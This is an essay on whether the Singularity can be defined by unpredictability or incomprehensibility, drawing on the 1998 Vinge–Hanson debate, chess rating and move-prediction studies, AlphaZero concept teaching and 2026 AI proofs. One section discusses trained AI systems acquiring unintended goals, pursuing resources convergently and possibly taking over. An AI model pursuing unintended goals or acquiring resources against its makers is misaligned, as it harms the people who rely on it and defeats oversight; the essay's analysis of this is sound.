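In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier explaining why he believed three hardness assumptions. One was ETH. The others were that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in an n-point network takes about n³. His main evidence was that many people had tried to do better and failed. All three assumptions were disproved in October. Anthropic lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which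 for a list of a billion numbers saves under 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. OpenAI proved a fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast programs can approximate the best answer to many problems unless P = NP.

Failed attempts to disprove a conjecture are weaker evidence for it than they look if people stop trying. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that belief in Erdős's conjecture had probably held back progress on it. But Ryan Williams had long doubted ETH, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

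Someone who planned around those assumptions in September 2026 would have found by November that several no longer applied. This was the closest the year came to meeting the first definition, and it required no change in mathematics. So far it has had little effect outside the field because the new algorithms are impractical.

A superintelligence might be able to break codes without contradicting any theorem, because most encryption depends on the unproven assumption that certain problems, such as factoring a large number, are too slow to solve without the key. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026) reports that Aaronson was "virtually certain", from several sources, that AI companies were holding back at least one major result in cryptography, though he hadn't seen any details. He wrote that the week felt like the beginning of an AI singularity as he had always imagined it, and hoped it would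 stay in his "little corner of the world".

P ≠ NP is also an assumption. If it is false and a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems exists, almost all encryption used on the internet could be broken. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of OpenAI's October results brought an answer any closer, and that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. He still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't find on its own, but he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

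## Whether a more intelligent agent can be predicted

Fortnow has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he could still rule some things out. For instance, AI will not next prove that some program solves the halting problem, because Turing proved that no program can. Whether ruling things out counts as prediction matters for the "predict" half of Kazlev's second definition.

### What counts as a prediction

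In 1998 Nielsen took Vinge's word "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". A few events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are nearly certain, but on Nielsen's account most predictions only give some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who had seen the polls could put Clinton's chances very high.

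On this account, the future is completely unpredictable only to someone who has no reason to favour any possibility over another. Yudkowsky's example is a chess position with 37 legal moves. A forecaster who knows nothing can give each move a probability of 1 in 37. Those probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, but calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose two people take a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90% sure of each answer and gets nine right, and the other is 80% sure of each and gets eight right. Both are calibrated, but the first knows more.

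So the strong claim is that nobody who hasn't attained the Singularity can do better than the forecaster who gives every move a probability of 1 in 37. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that we can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He expected such predictions to be much less reliable than today's, but he could already rule out some possibilities, such as faster-than-light signals.

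Nielsen's test is harder to apply to history than to chess, because nobody has a list of history's possible outcomes like the list of legal moves in chess. Someone who knows nothing, and so treats human survival and extinction as equally likely, gives survival a chance of one half. If they then split extinction into war, disease and accident, and treat all four possibilities as equally likely, the chance of survival falls to a quarter, though they have learned nothing. "No better than chance" therefore has no exact meaning for the world after the Singularity. This hardly helps the strong claim, though, since a prediction like the one about light would do better than chance however one divided up the possibilities.

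### Moves and results

The argument about Deep Blue is right that weaker players can't reliably predict a stronger player's moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than Mr. G if you would guess the same next move for both. He answered that the belief is about how the game will end. Out of a vast number of possible final positions, he expected one in which Kasparov has won.

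Chess players have a formula for how strongly to expect this. If one player's Elo rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is about

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives this as a close approximation to the tables that FIDE, the International Chess Federation, actually uses. Two equal players can each expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. The official tables, which FIDE (2023) reprinted in its current regulations, differ slightly, with 0.92 at 400 points and a full 1.0 for any gap above 735. The best chess programs are very roughly 800 points above the best humans, so the result of a game between them is close to a foregone conclusion.

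In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, entered weak tournaments where his strongest opponent was rated 2250. He won all 11 games. FIDE was treating any rating gap above 400 points as 400, which made his expected score 0.92 per game. For each win he gained ten times the difference between 1 and 0.92, or 0.8 rating points. According to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025), FIDE then began to count the real gap for players rated 2650 or more. Such a player now gains nothing by beating someone rated over 735 points lower, because the expected score is 1.0.

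Individual moves are much harder to predict, even for a predictor that plays better than the person it is predicting. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested how often chess programs could pick the move a human had played. Stockfish and Leela, both far stronger than any person, matched 46% of moves at best. Maia, a neural network trained on human games to predict human moves, matched between 46% and just over 52%. Searching ahead through possible continuations makes a program play better, but it made Maia's predictions worse. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia from a method intended to model how players think.

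These programs predicted about half the moves of weaker players, compared with about 3% for random guessing among 37 legal moves, so moves are partly predictable in Nielsen's sense. But the programs missed the other half even though they were the stronger players, so failing to predict what someone will do next is poor evidence that they are smarter than you.

Random play is also hard to predict, and Yudkowsky compared it with Kasparov's play in a thought experiment. He imagined assigning a probability to each of Kasparov's possible moves in any position, then building a machine that chooses moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move would be the same against either opponent, but he would expect to lose to Kasparov and beat the machine, which would sometimes make dreadful moves. If Kasparov made an unlikely move, Yudkowsky would worry that Kasparov had seen something,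 whereas he would assume that an unlikely move by the machine was a blunder.

Strictly speaking, these expectations are inconsistent. Someone who gave both opponents the same move probabilities in every position, and could follow every possible game to its end, would have to give both the same chance of winning. Yudkowsky recognised that he could hold both views only because he couldn't do that calculation. He instead bases his expectation that Kasparov will win on Kasparov's record and the fact that he is trying to win.

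Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who offers to drive him to the airport in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive, even if he doesn't know where they are starting from. He only has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. One reader of Yudkowsky's post saw nothing strange in this, because a thermostat behaves the same way. If someone sets it to 20 °C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because keeping the temperature steady means adjusting the heating to the weather and the number of people in the room.

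Arbital calls this situation "Vingean uncertainty". As programs become more intelligent, we become less confident about their exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Yampolskiy quotes this description in the paper that contains his proof of unpredictability. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that must be run step by step to find out exactly what happens. Some of these processes are predictable if one ignores the small-scale detail.

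Predicting a more intelligent agent would be harder in the wider world than in chess, where a game has only three possible results and everyone knows which one each player wants. Even in chess, the expected score depends only on the gap in ratings, so the winner of a game between two equal superintelligences would be as hard to predict as the winner of a game between two equal beginners.

### Goals as destinations

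Bostrom tried to predict the whole post-Singularity world in this way. His argument from 1998 goes roughly as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values.
2. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they intended, and it will keep them.
3. Its technology will be powerful enough to make the world fit those values.
4. The world will therefore move towards whatever state satisfies them best.

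Bostrom called such a state an attractor, the mathematical term for a state that a system settles into from many different starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. He thought the list of plausible values might be fairly short, since it would include only those that influential people were likely to hold when the time came, and each would have its own attractor. He called this the track hypothesis, because events that started down one track would follow it to the end. If he was right, a forecaster could list the few possible outcomes without knowing which one would occur.

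The forecaster might still know little about the outcome. If the superintelligence's goal were to maximize pleasure in the universe, the forecaster would have to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, and Bostrom admitted that this could be hard.

One of Bostrom's predictions depends much less on the choice of values. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He gave no reason in that comment, but presumably it is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. At half the speed of light, the sphere would reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in under nine years and the far side of the galaxy in about 150,000. He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, economics would help to predict their behaviour. This partly answers the problem of evenly matched players, because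 an economist can often predict how competition will affect prices without knowing which firm will win.

The sphere conflicts with Vinge's idea that we see no aliens because civilisations past their Singularity are too strange to interact with. A civilisation taking over whole galaxies ought to be noticeable however strange it was. Our failure to see one is therefore weak evidence that either no superintelligence has arisen near enough for us to see or superintelligences don't always expand.

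### If the goals are not the intended ones

Apart from the sphere, most of Bostrom's forecast depends on the second step, which assumes that people know the superintelligence's goals and that those goals won't change. Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to "revolt" and adopt a worthier purpose. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

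According to a standard argument, an agent's goals would last because it would judge any change to them by its current goals. An agent that wants park benches, for example, would reject new goals that led to fewer benches. This argument is fairly convincing for an agent that already has one definite goal and can protect it, but less so for a system that its makers are still training, or one that has several half-formed, conflicting goals, as people do.

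The assumption that people would know the goals looks weaker now than it did in 1998. Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake, but developers don't write goals into today's AI systems. They train the systems, and training may produce goals that nobody intended. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains why a system's good performance doesn't show what its goals are. If several developers train AI systems to predict the next image from a webcam pointing at the sky, all the good systems will predict blue, grey or dark. But two systems can be equally good at steering, which means bringing about a chosen outcome, and aim at different outcomes.

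In chess, it is easy to calculate what an unknown goal does to a forecast. Suppose a player is 800 points stronger than the opponent, but there is a 50% chance that someone has bribed the stronger player to lose. An honest player's expected score is 0.99, and a bribed one's is close to 0. The forecast is therefore about 0.5, the same as for two equal players, and all the confidence that came from the rating gap has disappeared. In general,

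P(outcome) = Σ P(goal) × P(outcome given that goal)

where the sum runs over all the goals the agent might have. Greater intelligence pushes the last factor towards 0 or 1, but has no such effect on P(goal). If developers can't tell which of a thousand goals a superintelligence has, they face a thousand possible destinations, and it will be very good at reaching one of them.

If training fails to produce the intended goals, we can no longer rely on Bostrom's short list of destinations, but we can still make some predictions. If there is a 95% chance that an agent has one of the goals that require more matter and energy, there is at least a 95% chance that it will try to get them. Yampolskiy ends his paper on unpredictability with a prediction of this kind, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. He also quotes an example from Arbital, in which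 people find a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. They could still guess that its metal pipes were meant to keep a shape stable and its superconducting cables to move power efficiently. But the things people most want to know, such as whether a superintelligence would leave room for them, could depend on the goal they can't identify.

Even creatures that know nothing about human goals can predict people a little. Finney (1998), a programmer on the Extropians' list, gave the example of insects. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people. People sometimes try to catch butterflies, so the instinct amounts to a correct, if crude, prediction. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better, living off people who want to be rid of them. Finney concluded that humans might correctly predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding them.

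But insects evolved their instincts over many generations of living among large animals. Dodos had lived on Mauritius without any large predators, and by most accounts they did not flee when sailors arrived. They were extinct within about a century. People would have even less experience to prepare them for a superintelligence.

### Unpredictability as a definition

People can evidently predict some things about a more intelligent agent. Someone might still define the Singularity by its unpredictability, so that an event outsiders foresee wouldn't count as one. In 1998 Bostrom considered a case in which progress suddenly becomes very fast (which he called Verticality) and superintelligence arrives, but what follows is predictable. He asked whether there was then no Singularity, or whether there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature.

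Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past each other. He thought it unfortunate that some had made unpredictability a defining feature. Leaving it out of the definition seems much more natural. If the Singularity had to be unpredictable, a machine takeover would not count as one if someone had published a correct forecast of it.

Szabo objected that the definition is too broad. He wrote that by this standard the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is much of the weather. He added that futurists are bad at predicting the future anyway, and wondered what was new about an unpredictable one. A commenter replied that people can predict a good deal about markets and weather. Shares tend to rise in the long run, and scientists argue about whether the climate will warm by zero or five degrees, not by a million. The commenter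 thought the Singularity was different because we can't even say whether there will be humans afterwards, and can do no better than assign equal probabilities.

That reply excludes the stock market, but only by assuming the total ignorance that Nielsen had rejected. With a looser standard, the definition again includes too much. Szabo told another reader that few people in the 1440s pictured a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution. He didn't think either change was a singularity in any meaningful sense. Popper's argument is also too broad to define a single event, since it covers every discovery in history.

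Chislenko asked whose predictions were supposed to fail, since every prediction involves an observer who estimates particular quantities for a particular time ahead. He wrote in 1998 that the Singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had never tried to understand how civilisation was changing. Research organisations, meanwhile, might develop better models of the whole system than anyone had ever had. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer and keeps moving. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that if people become more intelligent as they approach the Singularity, they will also be able to imagine more, so the Singularity will always be in the future. A Singularity that never arrives could still be a horizon, but it couldn't be a turning point in history, which has to happen at some time.

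Kazlev's wording does mention the observers, who are "those that have not attained it". If unpredictability is the whole definition, this makes it circular. We can't tell whether a state is unpredictable to those who haven't attained it until we know who has, and for that we need another description of the state, such as Vinge's, which was superhuman intelligence.

Some of the 1998 commentators also thought the definition did practical harm. Sandberg complained that many discussions end when someone says we can't predict anything about the post-Singularity world, just as believers end a discussion by invoking the will of God. Hanson called the word "unknowable" a "mental block" for many smart people. He said many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for attempting any analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Bostrom added that if we can't know anything about the consequences of our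 present actions, we have no reason to try to steer the Singularity towards a good outcome.

The claim that the Singularity is unpredictable can be discouraging and still be true. Its discouraging effect is a better argument against making unpredictability the definition, because people can choose their definitions, and this one settles an important question before anyone has investigated it. Someone can also believe we are totally ignorant of the outcome and still want to influence it. The commenter who defended equal probabilities against Szabo concluded that anyone who wants a better prediction has to intervene and make it come true.

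### Vinge's retreat

The 1998 commentators most often attacked Vinge's statement to *Wired* that things beyond the Singularity were "completely unknowable". Vinge found this interesting because in the past people had mostly doubted that machines could equal humans.

In his replies he retreated to what he called the mild form of the claim, "qualitatively less understandable", which he still thought very credible. He admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for the strong form. His intuition still supported it, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. About the fans, he said only that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the change came gradually, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

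Vinge also attached a description of a post-Singularity world he had written for a science-fiction convention in 1996, and introduced it as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a "sic" and a smiley. He wrote that such a world was in a sense "beyond human knowing" before describing it. In this world, billions of linked machines, many of them superhuman, compete somewhat as bacteria do when they exchange genes. The losers survive because the winners use what the losers know.

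On 7 September 1998, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson found it hard to object to the milder wording, and turned to timing instead. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of further progress might produce superhuman minds and a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge expected such minds within decades and the transformation of the world within a few years after that, and Hanson wanted an argument for this much shorter timescale.

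In his next message, on 16 September, Vinge again left the form of the posthuman world open. He divided the possibilities into no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" (a sudden Singularity) and a "soft takeoff" (a gradual one). Although he is closely associated with the idea of an unknowable future, he was willing to rank some scenarios by likelihood. He ranked a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first. Second was no Singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software. These scenarios concern whether and how the Singularity might arrive, not what comes after it.

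About half an hour later, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept for people to debate, but now thought that by "singularity" Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson said that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

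Hanson's criticism was a little unfair. Vinge had offered an argument about speed, based on an analogy with animals and natural selection, though Hanson didn't think much of it. The phrase "big changes" also leaves out Vinge's point that progress would become harder to understand, which is not true of every big change. But Hanson was right that a concept compatible with almost any future gives people little to disagree about.

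By 2003, Vinge was again calling the world after the Singularity "intrinsically unknowable". Yudkowsky moved away from that view. In the 1998 debate, he listed unknowability first among the features of his conception of the Singularity, but ten years later he was explaining how to predict the result of a game without predicting the moves.

"Qualitatively less understandable" is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't work well as a definition of the Singularity. The arrival of superhuman intelligence is already enough to identify the event, and the forecast could be wrong. Superhuman machines might explain their work so well that people find progress easier to follow than before, and it would be odd to conclude from this that no Singularity had happened.

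On its own, the milder wording also has no threshold. Hanson saw no sharp horizon ahead, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", and a gradual fade doesn't give the Singularity a starting date. Someone could set a threshold, such as the point when forecasters can no longer beat chance more than a year ahead, but the date would depend heavily on which forecasters and questions they chose. For example, as a chess player's opponents get stronger, the player gets worse at predicting their moves but better at predicting who will win. The same opponent could therefore be past the threshold for predicting moves and far from it for predicting the winner.

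## Whether people could understand a more intelligent mind

Kazlev's second definition also requires that outsiders be unable to *comprehend* the Singularity. How well people can predict something is a poor guide to how well they understand it.

Meteorologists understand the weather fairly well, in the sense that they know the physical laws that govern air, heat and water. But they can't forecast a particular day's rain two months ahead, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow over time. If an error doubles every two days, it is 32 times bigger after ten days and about a billion times bigger after sixty. Extending useful forecasts by sixty days would therefore require measurements about a billion times more accurate, even for a superintelligence.

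People can predict a result without understanding what produces it. Doctors gave aspirin to patients from 1899 and could predict that it would bring down a fever, but nobody knew how it worked until the pharmacologist John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. Similarly, amateurs watching a much stronger chess player can predict the result without understanding the moves.

"Comprehend" is ambiguous too. Discovering an idea, such as calculus, is much harder than following an explanation of it. A person might also be able to follow every step of an explanation but not live long enough to hear it all. Read literally, the second definition requires ideas that people could not follow even with a good teacher and unlimited time.

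### Why goldfish fail

Hanson argued in 1998 that a creature that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to grasp the general nature of a mind far more capable than its own. He disagreed with Vinge's comparison with goldfish, which implies that any creature is baffled by whatever is far enough above it in intelligence. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstract. He pointed out that even some "really stupid" computer programs can take in almost anything that people explain to them in enough detail.

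Hanson accepted that the best new minds might require concepts nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop those concepts, or at least learn them from someone else. He gave the example of quantum computers, which people had learned a lot about after only a few years of serious thought. But people can know the general nature of a mind without understanding its particular decisions, just as someone can know how a chess program works without understanding why it sacrifices a bishop.

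Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, made a bolder claim. He proposed that all healthy humans and all other thinking beings can comprehend the same things, with the corollary that he might never know if he was wrong. He based this on computer science. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any program if it has the program's text and enough paper. Ordinary computers can do this too, so an old computer with enough external storage can eventually do whatever a new one can. Sullivan thought that people seem to be universal in the same way. A superhuman mind might then differ from ours as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. He saw no evidence of a further difference in kind above us, like the one between a wristwatch and any computer.

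The physicist David Deutsch developed the idea furthest, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that universality tends to arrive in a jump. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, whereas ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place are enough for every whole number. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump when people became able to create new explanations, and he calls people "universal explainers". His case against a higher kind of mind goes roughly as follows:

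1. A greater mind's advantage over us is either speed and memory or something else.
2. If it is speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, notes and time.
3. If it is something else, then parts of the world have explanations that people could never grasp, whatever help they had.
4. That would put a limit on human reason that no known law of nature requires, and Deutsch considers believing in such a limit little better than believing in the supernatural.

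The last step is the weakest, because Turing's result guarantees only that people can carry out any program, not that they can understand what it does. A clerk could work through Deep Blue's program on paper without learning any chess. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering notes in Chinese. His answers convince people outside that he speaks the language. Many philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself still has no idea what the notes mean, so their reply doesn't show that a person could understand a superintelligence by carrying out its program.

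So Deutsch needs universality in explaining as well as in computing. The history of science gives this conjecture some support, since people have come to understand atoms and galaxies with brains that evolved for different problems. But nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove a theorem like Turing's about it.

### Minds with a ceiling

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn saw no reason why humans should be the only species without such limits, and he thought the solution to the mind–body problem was beyond ours.

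His candidate was whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People know their own consciousness by introspection, but they can't learn about neurons that way. They know about brains through their senses, but they perceive only objects in space, none of which is an experience. He argued that a theory built to explain what people observe in brains would never need to mention consciousness. He concluded that people can't form the concept that links the brain to consciousness. He thought the link was not magical and that a different kind of mind might find it quite simple.

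Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey doesn't understand the *question* of what electrons are, whereas people understand and debate the question of how brains produce consciousness. This is a good objection to McGinn's example, but it doesn't rule out closure in general. There might be other questions that people can't even ask, and then nobody would notice they were missing. Sullivan's corollary covers this case.

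Deutsch describes one big jump, which people have already made. Kazlev's third sense of "singularity" assumes many. Each is "a toposophic grade of creative problem-solving" that minds below that grade cannot comprehend. ("Toposophy" is Stanisław Lem's word, from *Golem XIV*, a story about a supercomputer that lectures to humans.) Orion's Arm numbers these grades, so a mind can pass one singularity and still have others above it. In this sense a singularity is a level of ability rather than a date in history. Individuals can reach it at different times, and one species could even reach it without technology.

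Even in the fiction, minds below the higher grades can learn something about the minds above them. Kazlev's entry links to another on Singularity Alert Services, which charge a fee to detect new singularities and warn subscribers when higher minds take an interest in their affairs. Minds from above the second grade, which the subscribers can't comprehend either, run most of these services.

Vinge's position was somewhere between Hanson's and Kazlev's. He conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson and that several of the reasons for his intuition depended on assuming that superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems.

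Vinge also described a superhuman that would be easier to imagine. The self-aware part of a person is probably a very small part of the brain's activity, and people rely on the rest for abilities such as creativity. Vinge suggested that a superhuman might have a similar self-aware part, "not much deeper than a human", that made decisions using lower-level processes enormously more complicated than a person's. It would seem to itself and others like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

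If Vinge is right about this, people could understand such a mind's reasons about as well as it could. If someone asked it why it chose a particular design for a power station, it might honestly reply that the others felt wrong. Neither people nor the top level of the mind itself could follow the processing behind that feeling. This fits badly with Kazlev's wording, in which only those who have *not* attained the state fail to comprehend it.

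In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge raised the possibility that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. Bostrom thought posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish in one respect, which is what their experiences feel like. But people can't know what it feels like to be a bat either, so this kind of incomprehensibility isn't enough to cause a Singularity.

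### A proof that takes 300,000 years to read

Suppose Deutsch is right, and people could understand anything with enough time. They might still run out of time.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. The proof of impossibility took up 200 terabytes, mostly simple logical steps that rule out one set of colourings after another.

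A person who read 20 bytes a second, or about 200 words a minute, would need 10¹³ seconds to read the proof, which is more than 300,000 years without sleep. Anyone could follow any single page, and mathematicians understand the question, the method and the program that checked the result. But nobody seems to know why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number, and there may not be a short explanation.

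Long proofs like this are unavoidable. Suppose a computer could calculate a formula f(n) such that every theorem stated in n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then settle whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that length. This would let it solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So however fast the formula grows, some theorems have no proof as short as it allows. A superintelligence could get through far longer proofs than we can, but it would still have no short explanation of some theorems to give us.

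Hanson granted that one person can cope with only so much complexity, but denied that the same was true of people working together. Eight billion people could divide the 200 terabytes among them and finish reading in about 21 minutes. Sullivan made a similar point on the Extropians' list on 13 September 1998, writing that no one person is said to fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He thought companies were already superhuman minds, in which a human chief executive makes decisions based on far more processing than any one person could do. By that standard, he said, the Singularity had already happened.

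People can therefore do things together that no one person could hold in their head. But if eight billion people each spent 21 minutes reading 25 kilobytes of the proof, each would know only that their own part contained no mistake. Together they would have checked the proof, but none of them would understand it any better than before. A Boeing 747 is a better example of shared understanding because its designers deliberately split it into parts, and an engineer can understand the landing gear knowing only a few facts about the wings. It is hard to say whether a superintelligence's ideas could be divided like that. If understanding one of them required holding a thousand interacting pieces in mind at once, a thousand people who each knew one piece would not understand it.

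### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have tested whether human experts can learn ideas from a machine that surpasses them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't know and teach them to grandmasters.

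The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the long lists of numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for a position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for the simplest vector v that met the condition

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's numbers for the preferred line and z⁻ its numbers for the worse one. "Simplest" here means that the sizes of v's entries add up to as little as possible, which pushes most of the entries to zero.

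Many vectors found this way would be useless or already familiar, so the team kept only concepts that were novel and teachable. A concept was *novel* if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in those of human players. It was *teachable* if seeing examples of it helped another AI system that didn't know it to improve.

In one example, White's queen and rooks threaten a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, though it looks wrong and gives Black time to recover. The researchers found such ideas hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught them with examples instead of words.

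Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, give the share of puzzles on which each player found AlphaZero's move:

| Player | Before | After |
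|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. But each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over all three phases. If the phases were equal in length, the players gained five, three, two and one right answers, which raised their combined score from about 13 out of 52 to 24. Some of that could be luck, or the players may just have learned that odd-looking moves are often right in these puzzles.

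The filter for teachability matters more here. The researchers removed concepts that another AI system couldn't learn from examples, which made sense for their purpose. The result shows that some of a stronger player's ideas can be taught to the best human players, but it can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas can be taught to them. An idea that no human could learn would probably never have reached the grandmasters.

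### Digesting machine proofs

In mathematics, checking a result is easier to separate from understanding it, because computers can do the checking. For example, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July 2026, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with the work that led to the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the same day. Their check proves that the announced map is a counterexample, but it doesn't explain why one exists or how someone might have thought of it.

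Terence Tao took up that task a day later. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains that the condition in the conjecture means the map can be undone near every point. The counterexample meets this condition but can't be undone as a whole. This is common among functions that aren't polynomials. The function e^z, for instance, can be undone near every complex number z, yet it gives 1 at both z = 0 and z = 2πi. It was surprising that polynomials with a constant Jacobian determinant could behave this way too.

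Nobody had found such a map since Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the problem in 1939, so it was evidently very hard for people to discover, though not to follow. A stricter test of understanding would be whether the explanation helps anyone with the two-dimensional version of the conjecture, which a three-dimensional counterexample does not settle.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was similar, and simpler proofs followed within days. Simplifying a proof is decent evidence of understanding it, because it requires knowing which parts the argument can do without. It would be weaker evidence of human understanding if an AI system did the simplifying.

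Digestion can also be incomplete. On 6 August, according to TagTeam's *Feed retrieval for What's new on 08/06/2026, 18:49* (2026), Tao posted "A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample". The HRT conjecture, from 1996, is roughly that you can never build a signal by adding up finitely many copies of itself shifted in time and pitch. The word "partial" suggests that Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, did not yet fully understand the counterexample. It doesn't show that he or anyone else had reached the limit of what they could understand.

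Tao worries more about what people lose when they don't do the work themselves. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he compares AI in mathematics to cars in cities built for pedestrians. Human proofs are slow, but in producing them people become experts, map out the subject and record instructive dead ends. AI-assisted proofs can get from hypothesis to result without any of this, and often lack an account of how the result was found. He suggests building libraries of rough machine-made proofs for people to refine, and developing a discipline of "AI planning" to keep mathematics "walkable".

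His worry suggests that people could fail to understand AI's work even if no single idea in it were beyond them. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October. If each took a specialist two weeks to digest, one person would need over 14 years to get through them all, but 372 specialists could finish in two weeks. If machines kept producing ten such results for every one that people digested, the backlog would grow without end, and people would come to understand only a tenth of mathematics, even though they could have understood any part they chose.

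### If the gap were much wider

The AI systems of 2026 are poor stand-ins for a mind as far above us as Vinge imagined. They learned mathematics largely from human writing, and their best-known proofs answer questions people asked, in terms people had already defined. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, but people invented chess, and its rules fit on a page. A much greater mind might work mostly on its own questions, using concepts built on other concepts that no human had needed.

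Even if people could learn each of those concepts, they would have to learn them in order. A mathematician today needs about twenty years of education to reach the edge of one specialty. If some superhuman idea took ten times as long to learn, a student would need 200 years, which is longer than anyone lives. Teachers can shorten the time needed, as they did with calculus, which was once at the limit of what the best mathematicians could do. A superintelligence could presumably teach far better than any person, if it chose to. How much time it could save would depend on how much of the material a student could safely skip, which we can't infer from chess or the Jacobian conjecture.

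A failed lesson would not settle the dispute between Deutsch and McGinn either. If experts studied a superintelligence's explanation for ten years and still did not understand it, McGinn could say that they had reached the limit of human concepts, and Deutsch could say that they needed a better explanation or another ten years. A successful lesson would show only that people could understand that idea.

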